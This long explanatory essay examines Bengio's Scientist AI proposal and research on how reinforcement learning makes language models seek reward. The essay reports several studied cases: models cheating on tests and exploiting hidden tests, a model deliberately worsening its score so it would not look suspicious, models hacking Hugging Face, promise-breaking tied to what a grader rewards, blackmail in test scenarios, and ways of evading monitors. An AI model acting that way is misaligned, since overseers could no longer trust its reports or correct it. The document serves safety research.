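The theorem also takes the posterior's estimate of harm as its standard, so it does not cover hazards that an honest predictor may miss because the training data contain no sign of them. A second gap is that many small risks can add up. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, together they can raise its probability from one in a million to about 2%. The argument must therefore also assume that even a perfect predictor's guardrail would keep the total risk low. The theorem does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or harms that a single wrong answer could cause.

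### Hidden optimisers and knowledge without words

A network trained only to predict might still develop an *inner optimiser*, a part that searches for ways to achieve its own goal. The network could then predict honestly almost all the time and mislead the guardrail only when that served the goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that the inner optimiser would have to either reveal its aims in the explainer's reasons or make a coordinated set of errors. Training penalises such errors, and they argue that predictors that make them are rare.

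The penalty may be small. Suppose safety questions make up 1% of training and the predictor gives a harmful answer to one in a thousand of them. These errors affect only one training question in 100,000, and random noise could easily hide their effect on the average score. The argument therefore relies mainly on dangerous patterns being rare, so it still depends on the two unmeasured numbers.

An inner optimiser that could tell when it was being trained could also behave well only during training. LawZero's *Research* describes an experiment on language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers masked some of a model's internal activity or added random noise to it while the model processed a sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods use this kind of masking, so a model might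 be able to use it to recognise training. The experiment did not test Scientist AI predictors or show that any model used this ability to deceive anyone.

A related problem is *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows rather than what a person would say. The Scientist AI should do better than an ordinary language model here, because users can use the syntax reserved for facts to ask whether a statement is true. People can also read the explainer's reasons, which are in ordinary language. Bengio (2025) writes in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

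That would be an improvement, but it would not solve the problem. A network could detect a pattern in medical scans that no English sentence describes, and then neither the explainer nor a user could query the network about it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that hidden knowledge becomes dangerous only when it leads to coordinated errors on safety questions. They also assume that the predictor learns to use the syntax for facts correctly in areas such as politics and psychology, where almost all the training data record only what people have said.

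### Forecasts that change what happens

Publishing a prediction can change the outcome, as with the forecast of a company's profit. Bengio's example is an election in which voters believe whatever the AI forecasts. Suppose a candidate has a 90% chance of winning if the published forecast is at least 50%, and a 10% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 90% and 10% would both be accurate if published, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to publish.

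In other cases no forecast can be accurate. Suppose drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast chance of a jam is at least 50%, which cuts the real chance to 10%. When the forecast is lower, they all take the bridge and the real chance rises to 90%. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 40 percentage points.

Bengio and colleagues handle this by asking the predictor a different question. Instead of asking for the chance that the candidate wins, the scaffold asks what the chance would be if it published a forecast of q. That question has one answer for each value of q. The scaffold then looks for a forecast that remains correct after publication:

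q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)).

Here "do" means that the system treats publication as an action and works out its effects. The counterfactual oracle avoided the problem by learning only from answers that nobody read. The Scientist AI would instead try to predict the effects of its answers being read, without any reward for causing those effects. Fornasiere and colleagues write that answering such questions accurately is still an open problem.

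If several forecasts would be correct, the scaffold chooses among them by a rule that people can inspect. It might pick the forecast with the lowest risk of harm, or the least specific one. In the election, such a rule might still decide who wins, and there may be no neutral rule. Still, people can see and argue about the choice, which is better than leaving it hidden in a network. It might be safest, though, to publish no forecast.

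### Competing with systems that act

The essay *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system barred from exploring will always lag behind those that can explore. The author also doubts that it could learn cause and effect without acting. For example, records may show that accidents and traffic jams tend to happen together, but not which causes the other.

One commenter replied that causes usually come before their effects, and that people mostly use causal language correctly. Another thought that a system relying on these patterns would be an index of human knowledge, not a scientist. But records can also include other people's experiments. If a city closed a randomly chosen lane each week and recorded the traffic, the predictor could learn the effect of a closure without closing anything itself. The criticism is much stronger for questions that nobody has yet tested.

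Bengio expects the predictor to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size, because it would use the same kinds of network and mostly the same text. He also thinks its structured reasoning could make it more capable. Using it as a guardrail for a company's existing agent would roughly double the computing cost if it had to be as capable as the agent, though Bengio thinks a specialised guardrail could be smaller. Adapting an existing language model would be cheaper than training the predictor from scratch, but his guarantees would no longer hold.

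No results from a trained Scientist AI had appeared by early December 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the formal argument and proposed experiments to test its assumptions. In July, LawZero received computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core parts of the system (LawZero, 2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described it as under construction in November. Bengio plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch, to see whether they become more honest without losing ability. Until somebody does this, the claim that the design can compete is a reasonable hope based on its similarity to existing models.

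### Who decides what to investigate

Motivation helps people decide what to think about as well as what to do. The Scientist AI divides these decisions among several components, so it is a useful test of whether a capable planner needs anything like motivation.

For a single question, the explainer does most of the selecting of what to consider. Fornasiere and colleagues call it the generator and write that it "directs attention" to relevant features of the world. Its role resembles that of the examiners who gave LD hints about how to sort his cards. Training teaches it to tell useful thoughts from useless ones by favouring reasons that help explain the records. In forecasting when a driver will arrive, for example, it would learn to consider the bridge rather than the colour of the car, because only the bridge improves the forecast. This standard can be defined entirely by the problem, as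 a chess program's score for its pieces is, so the explainer does not need hunger, curiosity or a stake in the driver's arrival.

Fornasiere and colleagues add that the explainer doesn't have to be neutral, because the predictor checks what it proposes. This check protects against false statements better than against omissions. Suppose a plan has a 0.1% chance of causing a fire and a 5% chance of poisoning a river, and the explainer mentions only the fire. The predictor could rate the fire risk correctly, and the guardrail could still approve the plan. Training should penalise such omissions, and the predictor can also estimate the total risk without the explainer. Both protections depend on training having covered similar enough questions. If it hasn't, an explainer with a goal of its own could do harm by leaving out risks.

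The Scientist AI answers questions but doesn't choose the next one to ask. If two theories fit all the past data equally well, it averages their predictions and has no drive to find out which is right, like the professor who answered his neurologist's questions well and then sat in silence. Someone who wants to cure a disease also needs to know which experiment to run next, and either a person or the scaffold has to choose it.

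Bengio suggests choosing experiments by *information gain*, the expected fall in uncertainty:

gain = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the result.

Suppose theories A and B are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. In one experiment, a positive result has a 90% chance if A is true and a 10% chance if B is true. Either result will make one theory 90% likely, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the information gain is 0.53 bits. In a second experiment, a positive result has a 90% chance under both theories, so the information gain is zero. A scaffold that compares these gains will run the first experiment.

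This rule serves the same function as curiosity without any feeling or incentive salience, but following it still means pursuing a goal, which is knowledge. A scaffold that followed it without limit would have reasons to acquire more laboratories, sensors and computers. The whole system can therefore have a stake in outcomes even if the predictor has none. *Discovering Agents* (2022) observes that in advanced reinforcement learning systems, a goal-directed agent can emerge from components that are not agents themselves.

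Unlike with a brain, people can read the scaffold's goal, limit its budget and tell it when to stop. The guardrail can also reject harmful experiments, but a powerful search may find harmful actions that it misses. If the guardrail wrongly approves one in a million harmful actions, a scaffold that tries ten million of them will find about ten that pass. To address this, Bengio proposes training the part that chooses actions together with the guardrail, so that this part avoids cases where the guardrail is unsure.

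He told 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics can give such an agent the same guarantees. The 2026 paper does not show this and states that the safety of agents built on the predictor is outside its scope. It also warns that training the predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure the design is meant to remove.

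## How training on outcomes produces goal pursuit

Most AI developers apply this pressure on purpose. Once a language model can predict text, they give it tasks whose results a program can check, such as fixing a bug or solving a maths problem, and use reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever it did when it succeeded. This outcome-based training makes models more capable, but it can also strengthen habits and aims that nobody intended to reward, including an aim to satisfy whatever is scoring the model.

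### From predicting people to earning reward

Knowing what people want makes it easier to predict what they will write. Suppose a model is learning to continue an email from a customer whose parcel never arrived. The customer may begin politely, then threaten a bad review, then demand to speak to a manager. A model that represents the customer's goal of getting a refund can predict these steps more easily. It has then learned how a person pursues a refund, though it may write that way only when the text calls for it. Bengio and colleagues warn that models can pick up human drives in this way, and argue that rewarding answers for their effect on human raters makes the problem worse.

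Reinforcement learning changes how often each kind of behaviour appears. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and a *grader*, usually automated, scores each attempt. Suppose 6 of 8 attempts at a programming task pass the tests and score 1, while the other 2 score 0. The average score is 0.75, so each passing attempt is 0.25 above average and each failing attempt is 0.75 below it. The training program adjusts the network to make the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely.

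The score doesn't show which of the model's thoughts made an attempt pass. If the model began five of the six passing attempts by working out what the tests would check, and neither of the two failing attempts that way, training will make it start that way more often, whether or not doing so helped it pass.

*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) uses the term *cognitive pattern* for a computation inside an AI that influences what it does. Training on outcomes changes how much influence each pattern has, but it can only reward patterns that occur, so the result depends heavily on what the model learned from text. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as amplifying behaviours that a model learned in earlier training.

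### An equation for the spread of a trait

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an exact equation for how much a trait changes in one update:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

Here s is how much of the trait an answer shows, T is the average of s over all the answers the model might give, and ω is the factor by which the update changes an answer's probability. The first term is a covariance, which is positive if answers that show more of the trait tend to become more likely. The second term covers changes in s for the same answer. It is zero for traits visible in the text, such as flattery, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can matter for traits measured inside the network, because an update may change how the network stores a concept. George Price published the same equation in 1970 to describe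 evolution.

Suppose 20% of a model's attempts at a task include a thought about how the grader will check the answer. Those attempts succeed 80% of the time and the others 50% of the time, so the overall success rate is 56%. An update then makes each successful attempt 11% more likely and each failed one 14% less likely. The share of attempts that include the thought becomes

0.2 × (0.8 × 1.11 + 0.2 × 0.86) = 0.212,

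a rise of 1.2 percentage points. The thought would have spread just as fast if it had done nothing useful and merely tended to occur in the more careful attempts. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*.

The researchers tested the equation on a language model with half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." The grader rewarded only correct answers, and the hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. When most hints are right, answers that agree with the hint are usually correct, so training can increase deference even though nobody rewards deference itself. The researchers measured deference on 512 other questions by how far a wrong hint shifted the model towards the wrong answer. The equation's estimates closely matched the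 measured changes.

This match is less useful for prediction than it sounds, because one needs the updated model to calculate ω. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) uses an approximation that avoids this problem:

ΔT ≈ η Cov(s, r),

where r is the reward and η depends on the learning rate and the number of updates. Developers can estimate the covariance from answers the present model gives, before training it any further. In the example above, the covariance between the thought and success is 0.048, and with η at 0.25 the forecast is again 1.2 points. The approximation is local, meaning that it applies to a few hundred steps of training from a given starting point.

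The starting point also matters. If a share p of attempts includes the thought, and those attempts have a success rate 30 points higher than the rest, the covariance is 0.3 × p(1 − p). When p is 20%, one update raises it by 1.2 points. When p is 1%, the increase is only 0.07 points, and when p is zero there is none. A trait that is already fairly common therefore spreads much faster than a rare one. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores such effects under the name "rich-get-richer dynamics".

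### Why varied training favours general strategies

If developers train a model on a single kind of task, a trick that works only there can do very well. If they train it on many kinds, each trick gets little practice, while a strategy that works everywhere gets practice all the time. Suppose a trick's odds rise by 10% whenever training includes its own kind of task, and a general strategy's odds rise by 5% on every task. After 100 updates divided equally among the kinds of task, the odds have grown as follows:

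| Kinds of task | Each trick | General strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,800 times | 130 times |
| 10 | 2.6 times | 130 times |
| 50 | 1.2 times | 130 times |

With enough variety in training, reward-seeking reasoning could become dominant however rare it was at the start. If the odds of this general strategy are initially a hundredth of each trick's, it is behind after training on ten kinds of task (1.3 against 2.6) but slightly ahead after training on fifty (1.3 against 1.2). *Physics of RL* reports a similar trade-off in a more careful toy model.

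Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Most arguments about how traits spread are still qualitative, and the framework is meant to give researchers measurements for testing them.

The arithmetic in the table assumes that all the tasks share a single computation for the general strategy. If the network learned a separate version for each kind of task, the general strategy would lose its advantage. The arithmetic also doesn't show why training should favor "work out what the grader will reward" over "do what the user asked", which works on nearly every task too. When the grader rewards exactly what the user wants, both strategies earn the same reward, so training favors neither. The first can gain an advantage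 when the grader makes mistakes. For example, if a faulty test accepts a program that doesn't work, a model that aims to satisfy the test can earn a reward where a model that aims to help the user earns nothing.

A model might also earn reward as a means to something else, for example to keep developers from changing a long-term goal it already has. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to think this is less likely. Such a model needs extra reasoning about why earning reward serves its real goal and when to stop. If that reasoning never changes what the model does in training, the reasoning adds no reward and may fade, leaving a model that simply seeks reward. This is plausible, but training also puts no direct pressure against reasoning that doesn't affect the score.

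### Shaped by reward or seeking it

Neuroscientists disagree about whether dopamine mainly supports learning or motivation. In reinforcement learning for language models, reward is designed as a teaching signal, a number that the training program uses to adjust the network. The model does not need to receive this number as an input. Mice without dopamine rarely seek food, but a language model keeps working after deployment, when its weights are fixed and there is no reward.

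Reward can therefore shape a model that does not seek reward. Betley repeats an example of a machine with a pattern like "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it". Reward may have strengthened this pattern, but the pattern responds to trash, so it would give the machine no reason to grab a reward counter if it came across one.

Language models, however, are trained on text about graders, unit tests and reinforcement learning. A model can represent its grader, predict what will score well and choose its answer accordingly, so that a belief about reward also motivates it. *Reward-seeking* is the extent to which a model does this. It is closer to cognitive desire than to incentive salience because it works through a belief. In the formula for the two kinds of goal, H would be the grader's expected approval, and w would be greater than zero.

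People often confuse reward-seeking with *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates the two with four cases:

| | Behaves as intended | Hacks the reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks reward** | Avoids rigging the tests because a grader would probably notice | Rigs the tests because that would score higher |
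| **Does not seek reward** | Solves the problem without thinking about scores | A game-playing program steers a boat in circles to collect points |

The boat's program had no concept of reward, so it cannot have been seeking it. The well-behaved reward-seeker is more worrying, because it is honest only while it expects somebody to check. Meinke argues that reward-seeking explains why AI models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Training had surely never rewarded this, so the models must have worked out that it would help them score well.

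Cheating rates are therefore weak evidence about what a model wants. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. The model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. The rate matters a lot to anyone relying on the model's work. But a model may cheat often out of a learned habit like the boat's, and a reward-seeker may cheat rarely because it expects to be caught. A model that cheats to finish one task may also drop that aim when the task ends.

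A model's behavior after cheating can reveal more than the cheating itself. Anthropic reported that a version of Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately made its solution worse because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The boat's program could not have done this because it had no internal model of a person checking its work.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

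A model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They described an imaginary world in which OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A language model expanded each party's preference into about 4,600 fake articles, memos and transcripts. In a second imaginary world, the preferences were reversed. They trained one copy of a model on each world and then gave both copies the same programming tasks. Neither style is better, so any difference between the copies should reflect whose preference the model is trying to satisfy.

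If R₁ is how often the first copy uses comprehensions, and R₂ is how often the second does, the measure is the difference in log-odds:

gap = logit R₁ − logit R₂.

With rates of 70% and 40%, the gap in log-odds is about 1.25, and the positive sign means the model's behavior matches the grader's preference. Log-odds are more useful than percentages here because a model that already uses comprehensions 98% of the time can increase that rate by at most two percentage points.

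Simpler versions of the experiment can mislead. The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. In one such case, a model said it should choose the users because graders would reward that. Changing one belief at a time didn't work either. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that a fictional EU law required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and used comprehensions. Giving two parties conflicting preferences prevents this kind of inference. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

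They then applied it to saved versions, or *checkpoints*, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints on average sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and the law. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader. The trend was stronger in some tasks than in others.

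A further experiment put honesty at stake. The model had promised its supervisor to be honest, but had to break the promise to complete a task. The documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as disagreeing about which mattered more:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
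| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Learning that the grader rewarded task completion barely changed how often the late checkpoint broke its promise, but learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it do so much less often. The checkpoint could therefore keep a promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because all of them drew attention to honesty.

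This method resembles the outcome devaluation tests that psychologists use to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit in rats. Højmark and colleagues changed which behaviour the model expected to earn approval, without rewarding the model for either one. The model's behaviour changed in response, which would not be expected of a habit.

The results are good evidence of goal pursuit, if that means choosing an output for its expected effect on the grader. This aim can override a user's request. In one transcript, the user wanted an odd number, but attached data showed a grader that rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint noticed the conflict and followed the grader. However, the researchers picked such transcripts because they were striking. Their method also can't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, because both would look the same under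 supervision. And since o3's checkpoints had no safety training, the numbers don't apply to the product people used.

It is also unclear how general the trend is. Meinke, one of the researchers, writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This doesn't refute the o3 result, since Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning, or too little variety in it, for reward-seeking to spread. But the result does show that rewarding correct answers does not always produce a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues found a large effect from a different kind of training. Versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests shifted an average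 of 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the original model.

### Separating effort from ability

A contrastive test shows which of two parties a model favours, but not how consistently it pursues a goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a formal measure of this. It is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with some rate of error, than by assuming that it chooses at random. If there are two options and the system picks the one that serves the goal with probability p, where p is at least a half, the measure works out as

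1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A car that always takes the faster of two roads scores 1 bit. One that takes it 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, and one that chooses at random scores zero. The measure treats wanting, in the behaviourist sense, as a matter of degree, and it requires no knowledge of how the system works inside.

However, it doesn't separate wanting from skill. A car with a bad map might be fully directed at reaching the hospital and still take the faster road only half the time. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues measured ability separately. They tested each model on the parts of a task, worked out how well it should do on the whole task if it fully used those abilities, and compared this with how well it did. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from blocks that it can measure only roughly.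 If it averages several measurements when asked only for a block's height, but measures each block just once when building the tower, it isn't fully using its ability.

Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. How fully a model used its abilities was fairly consistent across tasks and was distinct from how well it performed. The design is much like that of the handgrip experiment with Schmidt's patients, who could squeeze as hard as instructed but did not squeeze harder for more money. Both experiments compare what a subject can do when asked directly with how much of that ability the subject uses in a task with a goal.

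This gap is evidence that ability and goal pursuit can differ in language models, even if they usually rise together. But the prompt supplies the goal in these tests, so the result, like a time horizon, concerns only U, the instructed goal. A model could score poorly because it was saving its effort for something else.

### Value and emotion inside the network

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs of what drives its choices. Højmark and colleagues summarise two findings that Anthropic reported in 2026. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of reasoning about a grader in about 5% of training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 was studied with a *linear probe*, a simple formula that reads information from a network's activity. The probe showed that the model represented tasks that were easy to cheat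 on differently from harder ones, and that this difference grew during training.

Anthropic then suppressed Fable 5's representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so it must have been using the representation to earn reward. This is stronger evidence than the probe alone, which might have detected information the model represented but did not use. The result still doesn't show that the model values the grader's approval. A route planner would also do worse if someone deleted the bridge closures from its map, even though the closures are part of its world-model, not its goal.

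Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) comes closer to finding something like a value signal. It identifies patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent particular emotions. Manipulating these patterns changed which activities the model preferred and how often it flattered users, cheated on tasks or used blackmail in test scenarios. This is roughly what we would expect if the patterns affected the pull of an option more than the model's knowledge of it, as dopamine seems to do in rats.

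The comparison is limited because the patterns track whichever emotion matters to the text at that moment, including the emotions of characters in a story. They look more like a writer's grasp of a scene than a lasting mood, and they don't show that the model feels anything. They probably originate in human writing, which would make them an example of a model picking up motives from text before any training on rewards.

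### Training with less pressure from outcomes

If a monitor catches only some of a model's cheating, penalising what it catches also rewards the cheating it misses. In terms of the equation, evading the monitor is now correlated with higher reward, so it becomes more common. A reward-seeker can also pass without evading the monitor, because punishing it for breaking promises may teach it only that this particular grader penalises broken promises.

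In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) use a monitor to detect cheating during training. The model still learns from detected cheating, but the training program confines those changes to a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. This can remove even kinds of cheating that the monitor cannot detect, while the model still learns the intended task. So far the researchers have shown this only in small models with simple monitors.

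Developers can also use the tendency of trained traits to spread beyond the situations they were trained in. Researchers rewarded models for truthfulness, fairness and accepting correction in realistic situations, and found that the models improved on most of the other tests of good behaviour, which numbered more than 50. This training strengthens a goal that the model holds across instructions instead of removing it. It also has the problem that o3 illustrates, since a model may behave well in such tests because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour.

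Google DeepMind's *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) changes how far ahead training rewards a model for looking. The name is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens a step according to everything that follows it:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA uses only the immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of how promising the step looks:

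rₜ + aₜ.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded if the program passes. The program always passes easy tests but passes thorough ones only 70% of the time, so ordinary training teaches the model to write easy tests. Under MONA, the program's later success doesn't affect the reward for writing the tests. If the overseer scores thorough tests 0.8 and easy ones 0.2, the model learns to write thorough tests. In experiments, MONA prevented this kind of multi-step cheating even when the researchers made no attempt to detect it.

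Under MONA, the model can learn only plans that the overseer recognises as good. A chess player trained this way would never learn a sacrifice whose benefit comes fifteen moves later unless the overseer could already see why it was good. This rules out some of the discoveries that make reinforcement learning valuable, and a company whose rivals use ordinary training may not want to give them up. MONA removes the reward for manoeuvring now to score later, but it still rewards the model for pleasing the overseer at each step, so the model can still learn to flatter or to cheat within a single step. Bengio and colleagues' consequence-invariant training would remove both rewards, but it would also remove the feedback from results through which today's agents learn to finish long tasks.
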